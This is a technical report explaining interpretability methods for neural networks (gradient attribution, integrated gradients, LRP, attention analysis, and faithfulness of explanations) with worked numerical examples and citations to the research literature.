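# Explaining neural network predictions with gradient attribution, representation geometry and attention maps

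## What the three kinds of explanation read from a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training sets by reducing the network's errors on examples. The trained network can label photographs or continue a text, but nobody wrote down the rules it follows, and reading the weights one by one does not reveal them. Interpretability research tries to explain what such a network computes. This report covers three families of interpretability techniques. Gradient attribution scores the parts of an input by how strongly a chosen output depends on them. Work on representation geometry examines what information the numbers inside the network encode at a given stage. Attention visualization applies to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and shows the attention weights a transformer uses to move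 information from one part of its input to another.

### From an input to a score

A network computes in layers. Its input $x$ is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The first layer turns this list into a new one, the second layer works on the result, and so on:

$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}\big(a^{(l-1)}\big)$$

Each list $a^{(l)}$ is an activation vector. A simple layer computes each new number by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous list and applying a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Each resulting number is called a neuron.

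The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible output. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ into positive numbers that sum to one, which serve as probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The gradient of a score $S$ is the list of its derivatives $\partial S / \partial x_i$, one for each input number. Each derivative is the rate at which $S$ changes when $x_i$ changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. One backward pass through the layers computes the whole list, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

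### The residual stream and one attention head

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the prompt "The capital of France is" can be cut into five tokens, one per word, and its expected continuation is "Paris". The model looks up an embedding, a learned vector, for each token. These embeddings start the residual stream, the running activation vector at each position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the vector at any point is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

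The language model Gaperon, studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. After the last layer, a model like this multiplies the stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get one logit for every token in its vocabulary. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so in the example only the stream at "is" has access to all five words, and the model predicts "Paris" from there.

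Each layer has two parts. A feed-forward block, which contains the neurons, works on every position separately. The attention heads move information between positions. A head at position $i$ computes three kinds of vector from the stream: a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$ for its own position, and a key $k_j = x_j W_K$ and a value $v_j = x_j W_V$ for each position $j$ up to $i$. The weights are then

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

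where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The head adds the following vector to the stream at position $i$, with the output matrix $W_O$ bringing the result back to the stream's full width:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Suppose the scaled query-key products for some head at "is" are 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0 for the five words. Softmax turns them into a weight of about 78% on "France", 10.5% on "capital" and just under 4% on each of the others. An attention map displays these weights, which form one row of the head's attention pattern. The head's contribution to the stream also depends on the values and on $W_O$. If the vector $v_j W_O$ for "France" were close to zero, "France" would add almost nothing to the stream through this head, despite its 78% weight.

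Elhage and colleagues therefore split a head into two halves. The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what it copies from there. The additive structure has another practical benefit, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out: a final logit is a sum of direct contributions, one from each head and each feed-forward block plus one from the original embedding. (The normalization step that rescales the stream complicates the arithmetic, and analysts commonly treat the scale as a constant.)

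### What each family reads

A gradient measures how sensitive the output of this computation is to its input. If the score for "Paris" has a large gradient at "France", small changes to that word's embedding would change the score a lot. The gradient doesn't show the intermediate steps, so it can't distinguish a network that retrieved a fact about France from one that completed a phrase it had seen many times in training.

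Representation analysis starts from activations in the middle of the network. A researcher might collect the stream at "is" after layer 15 for many prompts and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from it which country the prompt names. Success would show that the information had reached that position by that layer, but not that later layers use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, similarly argue that a good probe for refusal supports the claim that refusal "is decodable from this layer", but not that the layer computes it.

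Attention patterns show how each head routes information between positions, but they leave out the values. They also become harder to trace to words in deeper layers. By the middle layers, the residual stream at "France" contains information that earlier heads brought in from "capital" and "of", so a weight on that position can't be read as attention to the word "France". *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) calls this the entanglement problem.

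| Family | What it reads | Question it answers | Level of abstraction | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | Derivatives of an output with respect to inputs or internal parts | Which inputs does this output depend on? | Input and output, with the steps between them collapsed | The intermediate computation, and what the inputs were used for |
| Representation geometry | Activation vectors at one layer, usually over many inputs | What information is present at this stage? | The state of the network, described by properties and directions | Whether later layers use the information, and how it got there |
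| Attention visualization | The attention pattern of each head | Which positions did this head draw on? | Routing between positions | What the head copied, its effect on the output, and all feed-forward computation |

### Choosing the output

These readings mean little until the analyst specifies what each one measures. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores have no fixed meaning unless the analyst states the quantity being explained, what is held constant and which features may receive credit.

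The raw logit is a flawed quantity to explain because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that this constant may vary with the input, so two networks with identical probabilities around an input can produce very different logit-based maps. In GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, the raw logit of the target token is around −100, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) warns that a method whose credits must sum to that number explains an arbitrary offset. Image classifiers have a related problem, because a logit can respond to several classes at once. In an example from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a locomotive in the picture counts in favour of the label "passenger car" when the analyst explains the raw score,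 but against it when the analyst explains a quantity that compares the class with its competitors.

Probabilities take the competitors into account. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i p_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

and the subtraction removes anything that raises all logits equally. The price appears when the network is confident. With $p_c$ near 1, the sum is almost entirely the gradient of $z_c$ itself, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and the map fades just where the prediction is firmest. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities in general but make an exception for methods prone to this fading, among them Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps from a late layer of an image network. That exception is open to dispute. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) includes a picture of a cat and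 a dog in which Grad-CAM, applied to the logit for "tiger cat", wrongly highlights the boxer.

For language models, a difference between two logits is often the better choice. With $\Delta = z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}}$, the arbitrary constant cancels, there is no fading, and $e^{\Delta}$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 1 means the model favours "Paris" by about 2.7 to 1. This method requires a sensible alternative token to compare against. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such differences to study mistakes by small open models on four benchmarks, pairing the first wrong token with an alternative that put the model back on a correct path. They found a clean pair in only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, and the resulting attributions were informative in some cases but not others. A difference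 also cannot explain why "Paris" and "Rome" both beat "banana".

The choice of score affects how an explanation ranks the prompt tokens. For 120 factual questions, Nguyen explained the logit, log-probability and probability of the same tokens using integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the rankings for logit and log-probability agreed at 0.57, those for logit and probability at 0.62, and those for log-probability and probability at 0.47. The last two rankings differ even though the gradients of a probability and its logarithm differ only by a common factor at any single input, because that factor changes along the path. The exact figures may not hold for other models, since Nguyen tested only one and the method's scores did not add up properly on it, but the analyst must still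 report which score was explained.

Attribution is more complicated for generated text, because each token a model writes becomes input for the next. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which does help predict an adjective. If only the prompt can receive credit, it goes to "black". Both maps are correct, but they measure different things. In Nguyen's experiment, the model's own words received 29% of the attribution and the user's question 25%, with most of the remainder on formatting tokens. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary could easily conclude from such a map that the source document played no part, even though the map doesn't measure that.

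### Choosing the unit, the comparison and the scope

The unit of an explanation is whatever receives a score or a description, such as a pixel, a token, a head, a neuron, or a direction in activation space. To score a token by its gradient, the analyst has to reduce a vector with as many entries as the token's embedding to a single number. The vector's norm gives an unsigned measure of sensitivity, while its dot product with the embedding gives a signed estimate of the token's contribution.

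Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture already defines them, but that does not make them meaningful. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons and attention heads each respond to several kinds of feature. The individual numbers in the residual stream are even less natural units. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, and all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no particular reason for its 1,000th number to mean anything. A direction, which is a weighted combination of all the numbers, is a more sensible unit to interpret.

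An explanation of why the model wrote "Paris" also needs a comparison case. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for language models, makes the comparison explicit. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with selected tokens masked, keeps the response fixed, and divides the change in the response's score among those tokens:

$$\Delta F = F(\text{original}) - F(\text{masked}) = \sum_i A_i$$

A positive $\Delta F$ means that masking lowers the score. Masking all five words of the example would measure everything the prompt contributes, including that it is in English and calls for a noun. Replacing "France" with "Italy" keeps the rest constant and isolates the effect of the country. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution list several other baselines for text, such as all-zero embeddings, padding tokens and average embeddings, and warn that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

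Explanations also differ in scope. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research on why a model made a particular decision from research on how it solves a general class of problems. A heat map for one sentence concerns a particular decision. "This head retrieves the country" is a general claim, so it needs testing on many prompts with different countries and wordings, preferably including some where the claim could fail. Inferring from the general to the particular is also risky, because an effect averaged over a thousand prompts may be absent from the one an investigator cares about.

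### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can still be wrong after those choices are made. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will rely on it.

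People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by eye. They don't already know how the model works, so they compare the explanation with their own idea of how the task should be done, and networks often do it differently. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. For such a model, people would find a heat map that highlighted only the fish more convincing than an accurate one that also highlighted the fingers. Recent work still confuses plausibility with faithfulness. For example, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) credits integrated gradients with high faithfulness on a sentiment task largely because it highlighted words like "wonderful".

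An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its predictions.

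Many methods also return an explanation for any network, which is another reason for caution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to social emotions in a dead fish. The paper demonstrates a similar problem with BERT, a language model, using random weights, so the network has no knowledge of language. Across 300 film-review sentences, some of the network's activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A standard statistical correction removes the stray correlations. It is harder to catch results that beat chance comfortably but would look much the same in a randomized network, because this only shows up when the method is run on such a network.

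Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the network loses something, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue for asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input. Nobody has a direct measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

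Most of the stronger proxies involve an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or an activation. They do so because an observed link between an activation and an output may come from an earlier cause of both, and a gradient covers only very small changes. Interventions can test all three families in the same way. An experimenter can use a heat map, a probe result or an attention pattern to predict how swapping "France" for "Italy", or patching in an activation from another prompt, will affect the output, and then run the network to check.

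## Measuring which inputs a prediction depends on

The most direct way to find out whether a prediction depends on a word, or on a patch of an image, is to remove it and run the network again. The leave-one-out score of part $i$ is the resulting drop in the chosen output $S$:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus i})$$

Removing parts of the input one at a time takes one run per part. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that this can take hours for a single image. The scores also depend on how much the experimenter removes at once. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the scores concentrated on the main subject only if the squares were large. Gradient methods score all the inputs together, with one backward pass or a few dozen.

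### Sensitivity and contribution

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented the plainest gradient method for images, the saliency map. The analyst runs the network forward, picks the score $S$ of one class, runs one backward pass and shades each pixel by the size of its derivative:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The absolute value hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that it gives clearer maps for photographs. They suggest this is because the sign depends on the background. Brightening a dark ball on a bright background lowers the score for "ball", while brightening a white ball on a dark background raises it, even though the network has found a ball in both cases. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave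 the rest of the map almost black.

A more serious defect is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so $f$ climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the saliency map gives $x$ no importance, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Gradients can also look wrong on real images. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports that most of the high-gradient pixels in a picture of a camera lay outside the camera, even after the regions to its left and above it were blacked out.

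Even without saturation, a derivative measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. Ancona and colleagues use a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums in two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, which is useful for deciding where the next euro should go. But suppose the investor put in 10,000 and 100 euros. Then 10,500 euros of the final capital come from the first investment and only 1,000 from the second. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives these amounts:

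$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this "gradient times input" score as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model. In the saturated example it is $2 \times 0 = 0$, so multiplying by the input does not fix the problem there.

Products cause a different error. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (2, 3), the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2), so gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6. Each score is correct as a leave-one-out effect, because setting either factor to zero makes the product zero. But the scores can't be read as shares of the output, because they add up to 12.

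### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with both problems by looking at the gradient along a whole path. The analyst chooses a baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line from there to the real input $x$, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies by the distance each input has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

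For the saturated function with baseline 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5 and the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which now equals the function's entire rise. For the product with baseline (0, 0), the path is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $3\alpha$, its average is 1.5, and the score is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The same calculation for $x_2$ gives $3 \times 1 = 3$, and the two scores add up to 6.

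They have to, because integrated gradients satisfies completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = S(x) - S(x')$$

By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\partial S/\partial x_i$. Integrating each term along the path gives the score of one input, so the scores add up to the total change in the output, a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. Without it, an analyst can rank inputs by score but can't say what fraction of the total change each one accounts for.

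In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Their formula takes the gradient at the end of each step, so with 20 steps it gives 3.15 to each factor of the product, totaling 6.3. If the scores don't add up to the difference between the two outputs, as completeness requires, the analyst should use more steps. This check catches only numerical errors, not a badly chosen baseline.

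### Choosing the baseline

Moving the baseline for the product from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the path to $(1+\alpha,\, 1+2\alpha)$. The average derivatives are now 2 and 1.5, and the distances are 1 and 2, so the scores are 2 and 3. They add up to 5, which is the correct total because the output rises from 1 at the baseline to 6 at the input. The two factors are equally important compared with (0, 0), but $x_2$ matters more compared with (1, 1). Both results are correct because they explain different comparisons.

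Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score isn't enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that the network's score for "elephant" falls to zero, and a map computed from that baseline would pick up artefacts of the alteration. For images, they use a black picture. For text, they set all the embeddings to zero, which corresponds to no actual word. They justify this by saying that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors.

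With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, however the network uses it, because the pixel has the same value in the image and the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues raise the same problem with multiplying gradients by the image, giving the example of a black ball on a white background, which would never be highlighted.

A baseline of zero is not always a black image. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits that compute the same thing, except that one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are identical. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both produce different maps for the two networks, because zero means black for one and white for the other. Integrated gradients gives matching maps when the baseline is a black image for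 both. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that gradient times input always has an implicit baseline of zero.

The path from baseline to input is also a choice. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input all along the straight path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, and gives each input ½. Both attributions are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they concede that preferring one of these two answers is "somewhat subjective".

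Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they want researchers to report the baseline and path along with the heat map. These choices can have large effects. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

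### Noisy maps and coarse maps

Gradient maps of photographs are often speckled. Smilkov and colleagues traced the derivative for one pixel while changing an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and it fluctuated strongly. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, and repeats this $n$ times to get an average:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

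"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement from averaging more than 50 samples. The same averaging can smooth integrated gradients.

Their evidence for SmoothGrad is visual, so it concerns the plausibility of the maps. In 200 randomly chosen images, they found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients. The average of many gradients is also the gradient of a blurred version of $S$, so a clean map may describe a smoother function than the one the network computes. SmoothGrad can also add noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy samples have pixel values outside the valid range, and attributes up to about 12.6% of the noise to this. SmoothGrad doesn't remove saturation either. In the one-input example, small random changes around $x=2$ never reach the sloped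 part of the function below $x=1$.

Pixel gradients have another weakness, which averaging doesn't address. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show that some popular pixel-level maps look nearly the same for "cat" and "dog" when a picture contains both animals. Their method works with a late layer of a convolutional network, a type of image network that slides small filters across the picture. Each filter $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid of activations that still corresponds to places in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid of $Z$ cells to get one weight per filter, and then adds up the weighted grids:

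$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU keeps only evidence for the class. In a standard test of finding objects, boxes drawn around the highlighted area had an error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes based on plain gradients. (The test rewards a map for covering the object, even if the network relied on the background.)

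The result is coarse, often a 14 by 14 grid. It can show that the network responded to the cat, but not whether stripes or ears led it to predict "tiger cat". Averaging can also remove a filter that affects the prediction. If the filter's activation raises the score in one corner and lowers it equally in another, its weight is zero and it contributes nothing to the map.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

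Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, returns to the resolution of the input. It starts with the output score and hands it back one layer at a time. Under the most common rule, each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

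$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is a weight, $b_j$ is a constant that the neuron adds, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron with relevance 8 received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, those two get relevance 6 and 2. The rule is meant to conserve relevance, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the constants absorb.

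Ancona and colleagues prove that the procedure is equivalent to gradient times input with one change. At each nonlinear function $g(z)$, the backward pass uses the ratio $g(z)/z$ instead of the derivative. For ReLU the ratio and the derivative are equal, so in a network that uses only ReLU, the procedure gives exactly the same map as gradient times input and has the same saturation problem. In the one-input example at $x=2$, the constant 1 gets all the relevance and $x$ gets none.

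*Not Just a Black Box* introduces DeepLIFT, which fixes this by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its average slope is ½. DeepLIFT uses this slope to get the correct score of 1 in a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well, except in networks that multiply activations together, where its scores no longer sum to the change in the output. LRP needs an extra rule for such products, and a common one gives each factor half the relevance.

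| Method | $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) | $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 and 2 | 0 | One backward pass |
| Gradient times input | 6 and 6 | 0 | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 3 and 3 | 1 | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes |
| SmoothGrad with little noise | About 3 and 2 | 0 | About 50 backward passes |
| LRP with equal shares at products | 3 and 3 | 0 | One backward pass |
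| Leave-one-out, with zero for "removed" | 6 and 6 | 1 | One forward run per input |

### Why a single logit is a poor starting point

The warning against explaining raw logits applies to all these methods. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that a logit's gradient can easily mislead. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor $e^{g}$ cancels in the softmax, but the gradient of each logit $z_i$ becomes $\nabla z_i + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything. If $g$ is 1,000 times the brightness of the top left pixel, that pixel will dominate the saliency map for every class, even though the network's predictions haven't changed. Integrated gradients has the same problem, since its scores for the new logit are the old ones plus those for $g$,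 and they satisfy completeness as well as before.

Logit differences, probabilities and the loss (the error measure that training minimizes) don't have this problem, because $g$ cancels out of all three and so doesn't affect their gradients.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit maps of ordinary networks usually look sensible because a logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class. When they trained an image classifier with an extra loss term that strengthened this relationship, the maps improved but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Weakening the relationship made the maps worse. If they are right, a tidy map for "cat" may partly show what the network has learned cats look like, rather than what made it predict "cat" over "dog".

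### Products and normalization in transformers

Several operations in transformers prevent these methods' scores from adding up to the model's output. One is normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each block. Multiplying the stream by any positive number leaves the normalized result unchanged, and for any function with this property, the gradient-times-input scores sum to zero. Another is attention, where each head multiplies attention weights by value vectors. Both factors depend on the input, so gradient times input counts their product twice, once for each factor.

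*XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that conservation can fail badly for such reasons. It proposes CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights and the normalization factor as constants during the backward pass, so that relevance flows only through the values. A later variant, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and follows it back through the softmax to the queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that some early implementations applied special rules only to attention and left out redistribution through the feed-forward blocks. Current versions are easy to run. For example, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements LRP as gradient times input with a modified backward pass.

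Halving the relevance at each product preserves the total, but the shares depend on how the programmer grouped the factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 3$ and $x_3 = 4$. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the relevance of 24 splits into 12 for $x_3$ and 12 for the pair, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input 8 in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues use the term implementation invariance for the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions.

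You et al. then built two small attention networks without a softmax that gave identical outputs but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's maps for the two networks correlated at 0.79. Integrated gradients' maps correlated at 1, but their correlation with leave-one-out effects was −0.37, so passing the invariance test does not guarantee that a method agrees with the effect of removing an input.

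### How softmax hides important attention scores

A head's attention weights sum to one, so when the weight on one position falls, softmax raises the others. This can conceal how much the head relied on that position. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Removing the first position's attention score, the input to softmax, shifts its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Edin and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair.

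The gradient misses it for the same reason. Write $a_j$ for the attention scores, $s_j$ for the resulting weights, and $c_j = \partial S/\partial s_j$ for the effect of each weight on the output. Then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(c_j - \sum_k s_k c_k\Big)$$

In the example, $c_j$ is the value at each position. The weighted average of the values is 1, so the bracket is zero for the first two positions, and the weight is zero for the third. Whenever the positions with substantial weight have similar effects, these gradients are close to zero, so gradient attribution gives almost no credit to the parts of the network that produced the scores.

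To test whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues removed the two largest attention scores in many heads, separately and together. The joint effect was often larger than the sum of the separate effects. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes only the backward pass, in three ways. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. It treats the normalization factor as a constant, as CP-LRP does, and it halves the gradient at products.

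Raising the temperature works by giving more weight to positions that had little, so that they count in the comparison again. Suppose the scores are 4, 4 and 0, with values 1, 1 and 0 as before. At the normal temperature, the third position has a weight of 0.9%, and the formula gives a gradient of 0.0045 for each of the first two scores. At a temperature of 2, the setting Edin and colleagues used, the third position's weight is 6.3%, and the same formula with the new weights gives 0.030.

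Edin and colleagues compared GIM with five other gradient methods on seven language models and six datasets. They removed highly ranked tokens and measured how far the output fell, a kind of test that has its own problems. On a fact-checking task with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average relative drop was 0.69 for GIM, 0.65 for AttnLRP, 0.50 for integrated gradients and 0.46 for gradient times input. AttnLRP did better on some combinations of model and dataset, including the same task with a small Qwen model (0.61 against 0.51). Freezing the normalization and halving gradients at products brought substantial gains even without the temperature change. Adding that change helped further on most models but sometimes hurt on the small Qwen model, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show its benefits come from undoing self-repair.

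You et al., by contrast, find that ignoring the softmax can improve relevance scores. On short film reviews classified by BERT, scores from CP-LRP, which sends no relevance back through the softmax, had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out effects, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP, which does. The advantage came mainly from the middle and later layers, and it almost disappeared on longer reviews (0.26 against 0.25). They offer two possible explanations. When a head spreads its attention evenly by default, AttnLRP still distributes relevance over all the positions. Its softmax rule is also a local approximation, which can fail when removing a token changes the attention scores a lot.

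The two papers also disagree about what attribution should measure, because leave-one-out is itself subject to self-repair. In the three-position example, it would rate both of the important attention scores as irrelevant. Edin and colleagues borrow an analogy from Judea Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Both are responsible for his death, even though he would still have died if either one had not fired. This is a good argument for using GIM to find out which words took part in a computation. A method that tracks leave-one-out is better for predicting what would happen if a word were missing, and for that purpose a score of zero for a redundant word is correct. A low correlation with leave-one-out is thus weak evidence against an attribution method when the input contains redundant words.

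### Following influence through a long answer

So far the output has been one class or one token. For long answers, common methods score how much each generated token of interest depends directly on the prompt and on the model's earlier words. They then discard the scores for the earlier words and add up the rest. If the model wrote an intermediate result using the first sentence of the prompt and later used only that result, the first sentence gets almost no credit.

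Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, recover the missing credit with a method called CAGE. It applies an ordinary attribution method to every generated token or sentence, scoring the prompt and all earlier output. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others so that each generated piece has incoming shares that sum to one. These shares form a matrix $A$, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the direct influence of piece $j$ on piece $i$. The total influence over all routes is then

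$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A^2$ covers routes with one intermediate stop, $A^3$ those with two, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself because influence only runs forward in the text.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes a calculation followed by an answer. The calculation depends 90% on the first sentence and 10% on the second. The answer depends 10% on the first sentence, 30% on the second and 60% on the calculation. If we count only direct influence on the answer, the second sentence appears three times as important as the first. CAGE also counts indirect influence by splitting the calculation's 60% between the two sentences according to how much the calculation depends on each. The first sentence then gets $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64$ and the second gets $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36$.

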